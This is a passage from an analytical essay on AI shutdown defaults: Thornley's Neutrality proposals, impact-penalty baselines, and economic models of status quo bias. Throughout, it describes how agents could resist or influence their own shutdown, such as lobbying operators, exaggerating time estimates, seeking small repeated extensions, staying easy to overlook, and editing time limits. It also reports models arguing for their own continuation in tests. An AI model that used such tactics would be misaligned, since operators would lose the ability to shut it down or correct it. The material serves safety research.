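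Calling the saved notes manipulation would be a stretch. Thornley counts avoiding early shutdown as resistance if the agent does it by manipulating users, but not if it does it by satisfying them. The factory is more worrying because it takes away the operators' control. Thornley suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that the agent is very unlikely to block them all by accident. Operators could similarly base their choice of default on more than one source, so that no single habit of the agent decides it.

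### Neutrality+ and the gaps it fills

Neutrality does not determine a choice when one option is better at one length and worse at another, as with ordinary investments. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or give that up to earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the $1 is better if the agent stops before the $3 arrives, and investing is better otherwise. A useful agent needs some way to decide, so Thornley strengthens Neutrality to Neutrality+.

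Let *X*ᵢ be what lottery X gives if the run has length *i*, and let *u*ᵢ be the agent's utility function for runs of that length. For two same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ *u*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) > Σ *u*ᵢ(*Y*ᵢ),

where each sum runs over the possible lengths. The formula leaves out the probabilities of the lengths. The investment gives 0 + 3 = 3 and taking the money gives 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent invests. In the legal-summary example, leaving the default alone gives 3 + 9 = 12 and influencing it gives 1 + 7 = 8, so the agent leaves it alone.

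Adding utilities from runs of different lengths requires a common scale. Thornley sets one with a method inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. If we want a point of quality to count equally in an early and a late run, we train the agent to be indifferent between two 50-50 gambles. One gives an early run scoring 4 or a late run scoring 9, and the other gives an early run scoring 3 or a late run scoring 10. The gambles differ only in whether the extra point goes to the early run or the late run, so an indifferent agent values the two points equally.

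Thornley derives Neutrality+ from Neutrality, this common scale, transitivity and a weak form of Independence. To illustrate the proof, suppose option X scores 2.5 if shutdown is early and 10 if it is late, and option Y scores 3 if early and 9 if late. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice between them.

1. Take an even gamble between an early run scoring 2.4 and a late run scoring 9.9. X is better at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers X to this gamble.
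2. Move 0.7 points from the late run to the early one, which gives 3.1 and 9.2. Points count equally at both lengths, so the agent is indifferent to the change.
3. The new gamble is better than Y at both lengths, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Y.

By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y.

Designers can also choose the scale so that the agent acts as if the lengths had particular fixed probabilities. If they use the original 65% and 35%, leaving the default alone is still worth 5.10, but influencing it is worth only 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 7 = 3.10. The score-maximiser valued influence at 5.50 because it counted the change in the odds. An agent with Neutrality+ knows about that change but acts as if the odds were fixed.

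Inertia also decides few choices under Neutrality+. The agent's preferences over all lotteries are still incomplete, but they are complete over same-length lotteries, which are the only ones Thornley expects a capable agent to meet in deployment. Suppose the early schedule is now the default. Keeping it gives a 95% chance of early shutdown, since the operators might still extend the run, and switching gives a 95% chance of late shutdown. If switching doesn't change the value of the work at either length, both options have a sum of 12 and the agent is indifferent, so inertia breaks the tie. If switching lowers the value at each length by a tenth of a point, its sum falls to 11.8 and the agent keeps the default because it prefers it. If switching raises each value by a tenth of a point, its sum rises to 12.2 and the agent switches. The agent with functions A and B would refuse even then, because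 B would fall from 13.75 to 9.35. A default is therefore easier to change under Neutrality+, so anyone would gain less by influencing it early.

### Influence that improves the work at one length

When influencing the default would raise one score and lower another, the agent applies Neutrality+, which sometimes favours influence. Suppose a runtime script lowers the early score from 3 to 2.5 and raises the late score from 9 to 10, while also making the late schedule more likely. The agent writes the script because the sum rises from 12 to 12.5. It would do the same if the script made the early schedule more likely instead, because only the scores matter to it.

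A more troubling possibility is that the agent can influence which runs are late. Suppose half of all legal cases are rich and half are thin, and the agent doesn't yet know which it will get. A late run scores 10 on a rich case and 8 on a thin one, and an early run scores 3 on either. If the late schedule has a 35% chance in either kind of case, late runs score 9 on average. Now the agent persuades its operators to adopt a conditional default, which gives the late schedule to 70% of rich cases and to no thin ones. The overall chance of a late run is still 35%, but late runs now score 10.

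If persuading them loses the agent no points, Neutrality already requires it, because the work is better at one length and no worse at the other. If points count equally at both lengths, an agent with Neutrality+ would give up nearly half a point at each length to get this rule. Inertia doesn't prevent this either, because the values of functions A and B also rise, from 8.95 to 9.30 and from 12.25 to 12.60.

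This is a version of what AI safety researchers call managing the news, in which an agent arranges in advance to stay on after good news or to shut down after bad news. In Thornley's example, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf, but only if a coin lands on the side that means higher earnings. The robot raises the agent's average total from $2.50 to about $3.33 in runs that end late and leaves it at $2 in runs that end early, so a neutral agent builds it. If the robot costs $1, an agent with Neutrality+ doesn't build it.

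Thornley doubts that this will cause much trouble. The agent has to bind itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it would no longer spend resources on resisting, and binding itself takes resources too. A neutral agent also won't spend extra resources on secrecy, so the method it uses will probably be easy to notice. The point about secrecy also applies at the setting stage, but the point about binding is less reassuring there, because a conditional default is already a binding arrangement and the operators put it in place. In the legal example they might be glad to, since they get better summaries for the same number of long runs. The danger is greater when the agent's idea of good work differs from theirs.

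### Success as evidence of the agent's own power

Influence can also look better at one length because its success would be evidence about the agent. In Thornley's example, the paperclip agent expects to make 3 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 10 if it resists, given that it runs late, because surviving after resisting would be evidence that it is powerful. If it stops early, it makes one fewer by resisting. Neutrality therefore doesn't rule out resistance.

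The same thing can happen at the setting stage. Suppose the agent doesn't know how much access it has to its company's systems, and thinks wide and narrow access are equally likely. With wide access, it can find extra case files and would score 10 on a late run. With narrow access, it would score 6. An early run scores 3 either way. If the agent leaves the default alone, the late schedule has a 35% chance. A serious attempt to edit the schedule takes 0.25 points off its score and raises that chance to 90%, but only if access is wide. A token attempt takes off 0.05 points and raises the chance to 36%, again only if access is wide.

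| | Leave alone | Serious attempt | Token attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of wide access, given a late run | 50% | 72% | 50.7% |
| Average score if early | 3 | 2.75 | 2.95 |
| Average score if late | 8 | 8.63 | 7.98 |
| Sum | 11 | 11.38 | 10.93 |

The serious attempt lowers the work's score by a quarter of a point, whatever access the agent has and however long it runs. Yet the average score of late runs goes up, because more of them have wide access. Neutrality doesn't apply, and when points count equally at both lengths, an agent with Neutrality+ makes the attempt.

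Thornley replies that surviving after very little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so a neutral agent that resists will do so feebly and almost certainly fail. In Thornley's figures, the feeble attempt raises the chance of a late shutdown by only 0.0001. This reply doesn't apply well to the example, because the late schedule had a 35% chance anyway, so a late run after a token attempt is very little evidence of access. The token attempt is worse than the serious one at both lengths, so the agent makes the serious one.

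Thornley also replies that running late after *not* resisting would be good news too, because it would suggest that people are willing to let the agent pursue its goals. Thornley expects agents to be less certain about people's willingness than about their own power, so this news should usually count for more. That depends on the agent, and the example doesn't specify how uncertain the agent is about either.

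Thornley's remaining replies are stronger. The effect shrinks as the agent learns what it can do. An agent that knew it had wide access would compare late scores of 10 and 9.75, and one that knew it had narrow access would compare 6 and 5.75, so both would leave the default alone. Making the serious attempt lose the agent more points also works. An agent with Neutrality+ gives it up once the loss exceeds 0.44 points, and Neutrality alone rules it out from 0.88 points.

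## The case that it depends on how, when and by whom the default is set

The arguments for and against early influence both assume that the agent's default is whatever schedule is in place when it chooses. A designer could instead define the default as the schedule the agent had when it was switched on. Any changes the agent later made to its schedule would then not affect its default. On this view, whether inertia gives an agent leverage over its own shutdown depends on what counts as the default, and on who can change it and when.

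Nobody seems to have compared definitions of a shutdown default, but AI researchers compared very similar definitions between 2018 and 2021 while studying how agents could carry out tasks without side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. They penalised agents for their impact on the world, which they measured by comparing the actual state of the world with another state, called the *baseline*.

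### Three baselines and their failures

In the method of Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives at each step

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*, *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the actual state *s* is from the baseline state *s*′, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines:

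- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

Doing nothing here has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

Krakovna and colleagues tested these baselines on simple learning agents in small grid worlds. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as fast whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Two of the penalties measured the agent's options, one by which states of the world it could still reach and the other by how well it could pursue other goals. With the starting-state baseline, both led the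 agent to remove the sushi, because the world can't return to its starting state once the person has eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Neither inaction baseline caused it, since the person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing.

In another world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline, most versions of the agent took the vase off, collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*. They did this because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so they were penalised for as long as it stayed intact. Versions penalised only for irreversible losses mostly avoided offsetting, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible.

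The stepwise baseline avoided both failures in these tests because it penalises each action only once, when the agent takes it. However, it needs a forecast to catch delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, and compare the results.

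### An off switch under each baseline

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) also tested whether these agents would disable their own off switch. In its grid world, the run ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables the switch in the first two steps. The results depended on the baseline and on whether the penalty counted every change in the agent's options or only losses.

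| Baseline | What the penalty counts | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Losses only | Leaves the switch alone | No test |
| Starting state | Any change | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
| Inaction | Losses only | Disables it | Disables it |
| Inaction | Any change | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
| Stepwise inaction | Losses only | No test | Disables it |
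| Stepwise inaction | Any change | No test | Leaves the switch alone |

An agent that escapes shutdown has more options than one that has been shut down. A penalty only on lost options therefore gives it no reason to leave the off switch alone, while a penalty on any change in options counts the escape as a large impact.

The two groups got opposite results when they used the starting state as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues attribute their agents' failure to leave it alone to the way the penalty handled delayed effects. They give the example of a penalty that tracks only the goal of staying on. With the discount factor of 0.996 from their experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 when looking one step ahead, but 250 when comparing the outcome with shutdown itself.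 Even the stepwise baseline failed this test without a forecast.

The choice of baseline didn't determine the agents' behaviour by itself. The same is likely true of shutdown defaults, whose definition affects an agent's leverage but not its motive.

How the designer describes the default matters too. When Krakovna discussed the trade-offs between baselines in a 2020 post, a reader proposed using the current state as the baseline. Another replied that this would give agents a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is currently running, so letting itself be shut down would count as a large change. An inertial agent could have the same problem if its default is "running", because keeping that default means carrying on, whereas keeping a default of "stop after 60,000 steps" means stopping.

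### Undoing changes that people want to keep

Krakovna's post also describes a drawback of the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. Once open, the door is part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to close it. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because it would have stayed closed if the agent had done nothing. But that baseline also gives the agent a reason to put the vase back on the belt.

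Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why both can't be right. An agent should undo what it did only as a means to its task, such as opening a door, but leave the task's results in place. None of the three baselines makes this distinction, so they call for a new one. Krakovna had proposed continuing to reward the agent for as long as the task stays done, but they find that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it collects the reward only while it is running.

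Later work has not resolved this. Naiff and Goel (2023) reviewed the same three baselines in *Low-impact agency* and found problems with all of them. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call an agent's performance detrimental if people end up worse off than they would have been if nobody had deployed it. Their baseline is the world without the agent, including everything people would have gone on doing. They use it to judge the agent rather than as part of its reward, so it gives the agent nothing to offset.

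### Five histories of one schedule

Each baseline corresponds to a shutdown schedule. The starting state corresponds to the schedule at switch-on, and the inaction baseline to the schedule that would have held without the agent's influence. The stepwise baseline roughly corresponds to the latest schedule, the one in place just before the agent chooses. The stepwise baseline and the latest schedule differ only if the agent's last action changed the schedule.

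Suppose an agent starts work with a schedule that ends its run on day ten. It reaches the choice stage on day four, and it has a preferential gap between any two run lengths, so it keeps its default. The table shows its default after five different histories.

| What happened before day four | Latest schedule | Schedule at switch-on | Schedule without the agent's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed anything | Day 10 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
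| The agent talked the operators into an extension | Day 14 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| The operators extended the run because the work was good | Day 14 | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| On day three, the operators brought shutdown forward to free the hardware | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 5 |
| On day three, the operators brought shutdown forward because the agent was making mistakes | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 10 |

If the default is the latest schedule, the agent follows every decision the operators make, including the one it talked them into, so its early influence persists. In the legal-summary example, this is the definition that turns a 40-point shift in the default into a 40-point shift in the time of shutdown.

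Using the schedule at switch-on cancels that influence, so the agent would gain nothing by asking for an extension. But it also cancels the operators' own decisions. When they bring shutdown forward on day three, the agent's default is still day ten. It doesn't strictly prefer day five, so the inertia rule tells it to hold on to day ten, even if that means moving to another server when the operators take back the hardware. This is the sushi problem again, with the operators in the place of the hungry person. The agent now resists a legitimate shutdown, which seems worse than the lobbying this definition was meant to stop. (A neutral agent would resist only if resisting took nothing away from its work.)

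The switch-on definition is odd in that, once the operators have rescheduled, the switch-on schedule no longer takes effect by itself, and the agent can keep it only by acting.

The definition that removes the agent's influence seems fairer, but somebody has to decide which of the operators' decisions the agent caused. The agent clearly did not cause the hardware shortage, but it did cause the decision to stop it for making mistakes, since the operators were reacting to its behaviour. A definition that removes everything the agent caused would therefore remove the shutdowns that operators most need to be able to order. Turner and colleagues make the related point that using the starting-state baseline means assuming that people have already arranged the world to suit them, while using the inaction baseline means assuming that processes already under way will do so. Only the stepwise baseline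 allows for people who keep adjusting things in response to the agent, as operators do when they reschedule it.

"Without the agent" is also hard to define. An agent that was never deployed would have no shutdown schedule, and sensible operators would have switched off an idle one on the first day. Lindner and colleagues point out that doing nothing isn't always safe either, since a car whose driver does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. For the driving case, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a more sensible comparison, such as a car that follows the road. The counterpart here would be an agent that does the same work but doesn't try to influence its schedule. It would be shut down on day 10, 10, 14, 5 and 5 in the five histories, which is probably what the operators would want in each case.

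It is hard to separate an agent's work from its influence on the default. An agent that saves its notes may be working well, making a longer run look attractive, or both. Operators who tried to find and reverse the agent's influence would therefore miss some of it. Suppose that in the legal-summary example, operators restore the original odds of 65% and 35% whenever they detect an attempt to influence the default, but the attempt still takes 2 points off the summary's score. The score-maximiser would then make the attempt only if more than 83% of attempts went undetected. Member A, which values a long run at 11 points above its score, would need only 29% to go undetected if it controlled the setting stage. If the attempt took nothing off the score, either agent would make it given any chance of success.

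Detection also has to come early. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can seriously harm people who have made decisions based on it. If a client has planned around day fourteen, the operators may prefer to keep the extension even after learning that the agent talked them into it.

### Who sets the default, and how an agent could reach them

The definitions protect different moments, so it matters who sets the schedule and what the agent can do at the time. Developers may choose a standard run length before training starts, when the agent that will run under it does not yet exist. Earlier models do exist, though, and developers may draw on those models' test results or use configuration files the models wrote.

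A policy on retiring models can work in a similar way. A model is retired when the company stops offering it to the public, not when a single run ends. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, retires old models to make room for new ones, according to its *Model deprecations*. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview each model when it is retired. One reason was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence. It strongly preferred ethical means, but turned to worse ones when the scenario left it no others. The behaviour of earlier models thus helped shape a policy that now covers later ones, though nothing suggests that any model behaved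 this way to influence the policy.

The interviews give models a more direct channel. Anthropic records each model's preferences about the development and deployment of future models, but doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement. It asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users attached to a particular model, and Anthropic then produced a procedure and a pilot support page.

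The first model to go through the full process was Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that the model asked for somewhere to share its reflections, and that the company gave it a blog. Anthropic also kept the model available to paying users, a decision it attributes to the model's unusual character and its popularity with users and researchers. Opus 3 itself said it was at peace with being retired. The case shows that a company will grant a model's requests when they are easy to grant, but it is not evidence that a model tried to change its retirement date.

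Operators who set a schedule at deployment often need to know how long the job will take, and they may naturally ask the agent. If they set the limit to its estimate, an estimate of 110,000 steps makes the late schedule the default. Giving a large number takes no more effort than giving a small one, so Neutrality gives the agent no reason to avoid exaggerating.

Each renewal during a run gives the agent another chance to influence how the default is set, and how it can do so depends on what happens when operators do nothing. Suppose they overlook one review in ten. If the run ends unless somebody renews it, a run they want to continue has only a 35% chance of getting through ten reviews. The agent can improve those odds by sending reminders, which the operators will notice. If the run continues unless somebody cancels it, a run they want to stop has a 10% chance of continuing past each review.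 The agent can then gain time by being easy to overlook, which is much harder to spot than reminders.

If the latest schedule serves as the default at each renewal, small changes can also add up. An agent that obtains a 5% extension each time will go from 60,000 steps to more than 110,000 in thirteen renewals, though no single request looks large. Measuring each extension from the schedule set at switch-on would reveal the total increase.

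That comparison fails if the schedule at switch-on came from an earlier run. An agent may start with files, templates and settings that a previous agent edited. Because the switch-on definition treats all of these as given, it cancels influence within a run but not one run's influence on later runs.

An incident from 2024 shows how an edit of this kind could happen. Sakana AI's system, the AI Scientist, used language models to write code, run machine-learning experiments and draft papers about the results. Sakana reported that when experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The limit applied to the experiments, not to the AI Scientist itself, and it was already in place, so the system was departing from a default rather than setting one. Inertia might not have prevented this, because an agent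 can strictly prefer a finished experiment to an unfinished one. But the system could edit the code that contained the limit, and a later run that started from the edited code would have inherited the longer limit as its default.

The agent has the most direct control when nobody has set a schedule. Suppose it books its own next run through a form, and the operators have left the field for maximum running time blank. Whatever the agent enters becomes both the latest schedule and the schedule at switch-on. If the operators remove the agent's influence, the field is empty. None of the three definitions helps here, and whether inertia can guide what the agent enters is a separate question.

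### A human who announces the default

In the simplest arrangement, a person tells the agent what the default is. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this as a game between a human and a robot whose only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences. The robot has to learn those preferences from the human's choices.

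In Benavoli and colleagues' basic game, the status quo is whatever the human would do without help, which in their customer-service example might be to refund a customer immediately. The robot looks for a better option and can carry it out, leave the status quo in place or defer to the human. When the human has several utility functions and can't rank every pair of options, they assume that the human keeps the status quo unless the robot's proposal is better. This applies Bewley's inertia rule to the human, not the robot.

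The shutdown model adds an instruction to each option. The human sends the robot a message containing a set of past choices and a value *a\**, which is 1 for "shut down" and 0 for "stay on". The status quo is to follow the instruction and carry on with the human's original plan. The robot can keep to the status quo, block a shutdown, cause one or defer. The human has a single utility function in this part of the paper, so incomplete preferences play no role.

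Benavoli and colleagues show that the robot will always obey if following the instruction adds a large enough bonus to the value of its work. With scores from 0 to 10, a bonus of 11 is enough. In the legal-summary example, if the human tells the robot to shut down, stopping early with a score of 3 is worth 14 and running on for a score of 9 is worth 9, as in function B. If the human tells it to stay on, the values are 3 and 20, as in function A. The inertial agent holds both functions at once and needs a default to decide between them, but for this robot, the human's instruction decides which one applies.

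A fixed bonus can fail when the robot has many tasks, because the gains from ignoring the instruction may add up to more than the bonus. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the instruction *lexical priority*, which means the robot considers the quality of its work only when two options follow the instruction equally well.

In the model, the robot cannot influence the default because the human sends the message before the robot acts. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out time, and that an agent might accept a loss now so it can manipulate a shutdown button later. Suppose, using the legal-summary figures, that the robot can act before the message arrives and can cut the chance of a "shut down" instruction from 65% to 25% by giving up 2 points of work. If it applies the same values at this earlier stage, leaving the human alone is worth 0.65 × 14 + 0.35 × 20 = 16.10, and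 influencing the human is worth 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 18 = 16.50.

Giving obedience lexical priority doesn't remove this incentive. The robot expects to obey whichever instruction it receives, so influencing the human and not influencing the human do equally well on obedience. The robot then chooses between them by the quality of the work, and the expected score is 5.50 with influence and 5.10 without it. It would therefore try to influence which instruction the human gives, and then follow that instruction.

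## Does it matter why the agent keeps the default?

Three agents can each keep whatever shutdown schedule they have, for different reasons. The first cannot rank the schedules. The second values a schedule more once it has it. The third prefers the late schedule to the early one but finds that the drawbacks of switching outweigh the benefit. Someone who only saw them refuse to switch couldn't tell them apart, but they may act differently before anyone has fixed a default.

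### Three explanations from economics

Economists have proposed all three explanations for people who stick with what they have. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, compares two of them. Behavioural economists usually assume that people's preferences change with what they own, so they treat the same person with different possessions as a set of different agents. Mandler objects that this makes many claims about preferences impossible to test, and makes it impossible to judge whether a decision left the person better or worse off. Mandler instead proposes that preferences stay fixed but are incomplete. Keeping the status quo is then consistent with self-interest, and people have no reason to stop doing it.

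Mandler's later book, *Economics without Preferences*, explains how inertia protects people. A person who swaps freely between options they can't rank may, after several swaps, end up with something worse than they started with. The simplest protection is to refuse any swap they can't judge. This is a reason to keep an existing schedule, but not to want one schedule rather than another to begin with.

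On the remaining explanation, the agent has a complete ranking of its options, but something stops it from acting on that ranking. In *Costly switching from a status quo* (Guney and Richter, 2018), the obstacle is a cost, and the agent picks the option with the highest utility after subtracting the cost of switching to it. *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) uses a constraint instead. Its agent picks the option with the highest utility, but if it has a status quo, it first discards every option that isn't appealing from the point of view of that status quo. In the most extreme version, it discards every alternative, so it keeps the status quo however good the alternatives are.

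### What a better default is worth when switching is costly

Suppose the late schedule is worth *D* more to the agent than the early one, and switching reduces its payoff by *k*. The agent then leaves an early default only if *D* is greater than *k*. Goldin and Reck (2020) apply the same rule to people in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*. This rule determines how much the agent gains from having the late schedule as its default.

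1. If the late schedule is the default, the agent keeps it and pays nothing.
2. If the early schedule is the default and *D* is greater than *k*, the agent switches. It ends up with the late schedule but has paid *k*.
3. If the early schedule is the default and *D* is no greater than *k*, the agent stays where it is and misses out on *D*.

The late default is therefore worth the smaller of *D* and *k*. In the legal-summary example, the scores are 3 and 9, so *D* is 6. Influencing the default still makes the late schedule 40 percentage points more likely and takes 2 points off the summary.

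| Switching cost | At the choice stage | Leave the default alone | Influence the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switches to late | 8.35 | 6.75 |
| 3 | Switches to late | 7.05 | 6.25 |
| 5.5 | Switches to late | 5.43 | 5.63 |
| 6 or more | Keeps either default | 5.10 | 5.50 |

If the agent loses 1 point by switching, an early default is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so leaving the default alone gives 0.65 × 8 + 0.35 × 9 = 8.35. Influencing it gives 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 7 = 6.75, because the agent gives up 2 points to avoid a later loss of only 1. If switching loses 6 points or more, the agent keeps either default, and influence is worthwhile. For this kind of agent, stronger inertia means a stronger reason to shape the default, but only up to the point where it never switches, so raising the loss from 6 to 60 changes nothing.

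This agent would also gain by removing its inertia. If it could eliminate the switching cost beforehand, it would score 9 for certain instead of an expected 5.10, a gain of 3.9. The 40-point shift in the default is worth only 2.4, before subtracting the effort. Mandler's point about persistence therefore has a counterpart here. An agent with a gap has no such reason to give up the rule, because functions A and B would rank the change differently.

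### Costs that are only apparent

People sometimes behave as if switching were a great burden when it isn't. In *Rationalizations and mistakes*, Goldin and Reck (2018) give the example of someone who never thinks about the alternatives, and so behaves as if switching were very burdensome although it would be easy. An AI agent could be like this if it considers a new schedule only when somebody prompts it to. Goldin and Reck note that the difference between real and apparent burdens doesn't usually matter for predicting behaviour, but often matters for deciding which default to set. When the agent sets its own default, it makes that decision itself, so the difference can matter for predicting its behaviour too.

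The agent's reason for keeping the default makes no difference if it would keep whichever schedule is the default, because then it never incurs the cost of switching. The reason matters when the agent would switch. An agent that faces an apparent switching cost of 5.5, and knows that the cost isn't real, expects to end up on the late schedule at no cost whatever the default is. It therefore has no reason to influence the default, but an agent with a real cost of 5.5 does.

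If the agent can't get the late schedule adopted as the default, it may lobby for an *earlier* default in order to run longer. Suppose the late schedule scores 9, the apparent cost of switching is 7, and the operators are choosing between an early default, which scores 3, and a very early one, which scores 1. The agent would later keep the early default, because switching to the late schedule gains only 6, but it would leave the very early one, because switching gains 8. If none of the cost is real, the very early default leads to a score of 9 and the early default to a score of 3. An agent that foresees this would lobby for the very early default as long as less than about 86% of the apparent cost is real.

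Goldin and Reck call such an option a penalty default, one so bad that practically everyone opts out. Using data from one firm's pension plan, they calculate that making employees choose is best if the real cost of opting out is below about 8% of the apparent cost, or $160 for the median employee. Otherwise, the best default is the contribution rate that the fewest employees would opt out of.

### The same two functions with a rule for adding them up

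Masatlioglu and Ok show that the agent in one version of their model compares options on several criteria. It leaves its status quo only for an option that is at least as good on every criterion, which is close to Bewley's rule. When there is no status quo, it adds up each option's scores on the criteria and takes the option with the highest total.

We can use functions A and B as the criteria. The early schedule with a score of 3 has a total of 3 + 14 = 17, and the late schedule with a score of 9 has a total of 20 + 9 = 29. Once a default is in place, the agent keeps it, because switching is always worse according to one of the functions. When the default is being set, there may be no status quo, and then the agent chooses by total. If we extend the rule to lotteries, leaving the default alone gives an expected total of 21.2 and influencing it gives 22.0, so the agent influences it.

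A, B and their vetoes are the same as before. The motive comes entirely from the rule for adding A and B up, which has no effect when the agent compares its default with a single alternative. The totals also depend on each function's weight. If B counted more than 3.4 times as much as A, the agent would favour the early schedule instead. Offering the agent one alternative at a time would never reveal these weights.

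Gerasimou (2015), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias*, explains inertia without a second rule of this kind. The agent has a single incomplete ranking that doesn't depend on what it holds. With a status quo, it moves only to an option it prefers to the status quo, and only if it prefers no other option to that one. With no status quo, it picks an option only if it prefers that option to at least one other and prefers no other option to it. If it can't rank any of the options, it picks none of them, so it would leave the choice between the early and late schedules to its operators. If it has to fill in a form, the rule doesn't determine what it chooses.

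Even this agent isn't always neutral. Suppose the operators ask it to pick from three schedules: an early one with work scoring 3, a late one scoring 9 and a badly planned late one scoring 5. It prefers the good late schedule to the bad one, but doesn't prefer the early schedule to either. So it picks the good late schedule, even though it doesn't rank it above the early one. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and Gerasimou's model is designed partly to explain why the effect is stronger when people are free not to choose. Adding a badly planned early schedule would make the original early one eligible too.

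Agents that can't form a preference may also fall back on caution. Mandler mentions people who choose the plan with the best worst case. An agent that judged each action by whichever of A and B gave it the lower expected value would get 8.95 from leaving the default alone and 8.25 from influencing it, so it would leave it alone. If influence took only 1 point off the work, the lower value would be 9.25 and the agent would go ahead. (This assumes that the values of A and B are on a common scale, which the inertia rule itself doesn't need.)

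A preferential gap therefore gives the agent no reason to shape its default, but the agent may still have one, depending on how it handles the gap when there is no default.

### Two agents that act alike once the default is in place

The agent with functions A and B changes the length of its run only if the score rises by more than 11, and it ranks runs of equal length by score. Suppose another agent wants a high score but loses 11 points whenever it changes the length of its run. It also changes length only for a rise of more than 11 points and takes the higher score when the lengths are equal, so the two agents make the same choice for any default and any single alternative. If scores range from 0 to 10, neither ever changes length. The match extends to lotteries if the penalty is proportional to the probability that moves between lengths. *Games with switching costs and endogenous references*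 (Guney and Richter, 2022) uses a similar rule, in which a factory owner who moves a few workers between tasks pays a switching cost only for those workers.

The improvement test for preferential gaps doesn't distinguish these agents either. When the early schedule is the default, both agents keep it even if the late run's score rises from 9 to 10. When the late schedule is the default, both keep the late one. By Thornley's standard of reliable choice, both agents lack a preference at the choice stage, although one of them has a complete ranking.

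They part at the setting stage:

| | Default early, late on offer | Default late, early on offer | Before the default is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions A and B | Keeps early | Keeps late | No preference about influencing it |
| Score-maximiser with a switching cost of 11 | Keeps early | Keeps late | Influences it, for 5.50 instead of 5.10 |

Guney and Richter note that, in their model, if an agent is willing to choose either of two options, an observer can't tell which has the higher utility, because a large enough switching cost could hide a ranking in either direction. They add that choices made without any reference point could settle the question. Choices in the setting stage are roughly of this kind, so a test for telling the two agents apart could use them.

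The difference depends on which changes lose the agent points. If it loses points only for changing a schedule already in place, it can avoid the loss by influencing the default beforehand. Suppose instead that it loses 11 points for each full unit of probability it moves between lengths, at either stage. Moving 40 percentage points then loses it 4.4 points, so influence is worth 5.50 − 4.40 = 1.10, and the agent leaves the default alone. A designer who produces inertia by penalizing rescheduling would therefore get one kind of agent or the other depending on when the penalty begins.

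### Preferences that change with the default

Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. It makes a default attractive because leaving the default means losing something. *Nudging to donate organs* gives the example of Bob, who values keeping his organs after death more highly when keeping them is the default. He may therefore stick with the default under both opt-in and opt-out systems.

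To apply this to shutdown, suppose an agent cares about the score, values finishing promptly at 4 points, and counts every loss double. If it holds the early schedule, moving to the late one gains 6 points of score but loses promptness, for a net change of 6 − 8 = −2. If it holds the late schedule, moving to the early one gains 4 points for promptness but loses 6 points of score, for a net change of 4 − 12 = −8. So the agent keeps whichever schedule it already has.

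At the setting stage it holds neither, and what it wants depends on which starting point it measures from.

| Starting point | Value of late compared with early | Most work it would give up for the 40-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither schedule | 2 higher | 0.8 points |
| The early schedule | 2 lower | None |
| The late schedule | 8 higher | 1.6 points |

In the last row, the shift is worth 0.40 × 8 = 3.2, but each point of lost work counts double, so the agent would give up at most 1.6 points. An agent that treats the late schedule as its own, perhaps because its previous runs were long, would therefore give up twice as much as one with no starting point. An agent that treats the early schedule as its own would prefer the early default. None of these agents would give up the full 2 points in the original example.

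This is a concrete case of Mandler's complaint. If the agent's preferences change with its default, it will favour whichever schedule it ends up with, early or late, and neither of these later preferences has a better claim to represent the agent before the default is set. We therefore can't derive a motive to shape the default from the explanation alone. We also need to know what the agent prefers when the default is being set, and its later refusals to switch don't reveal that.

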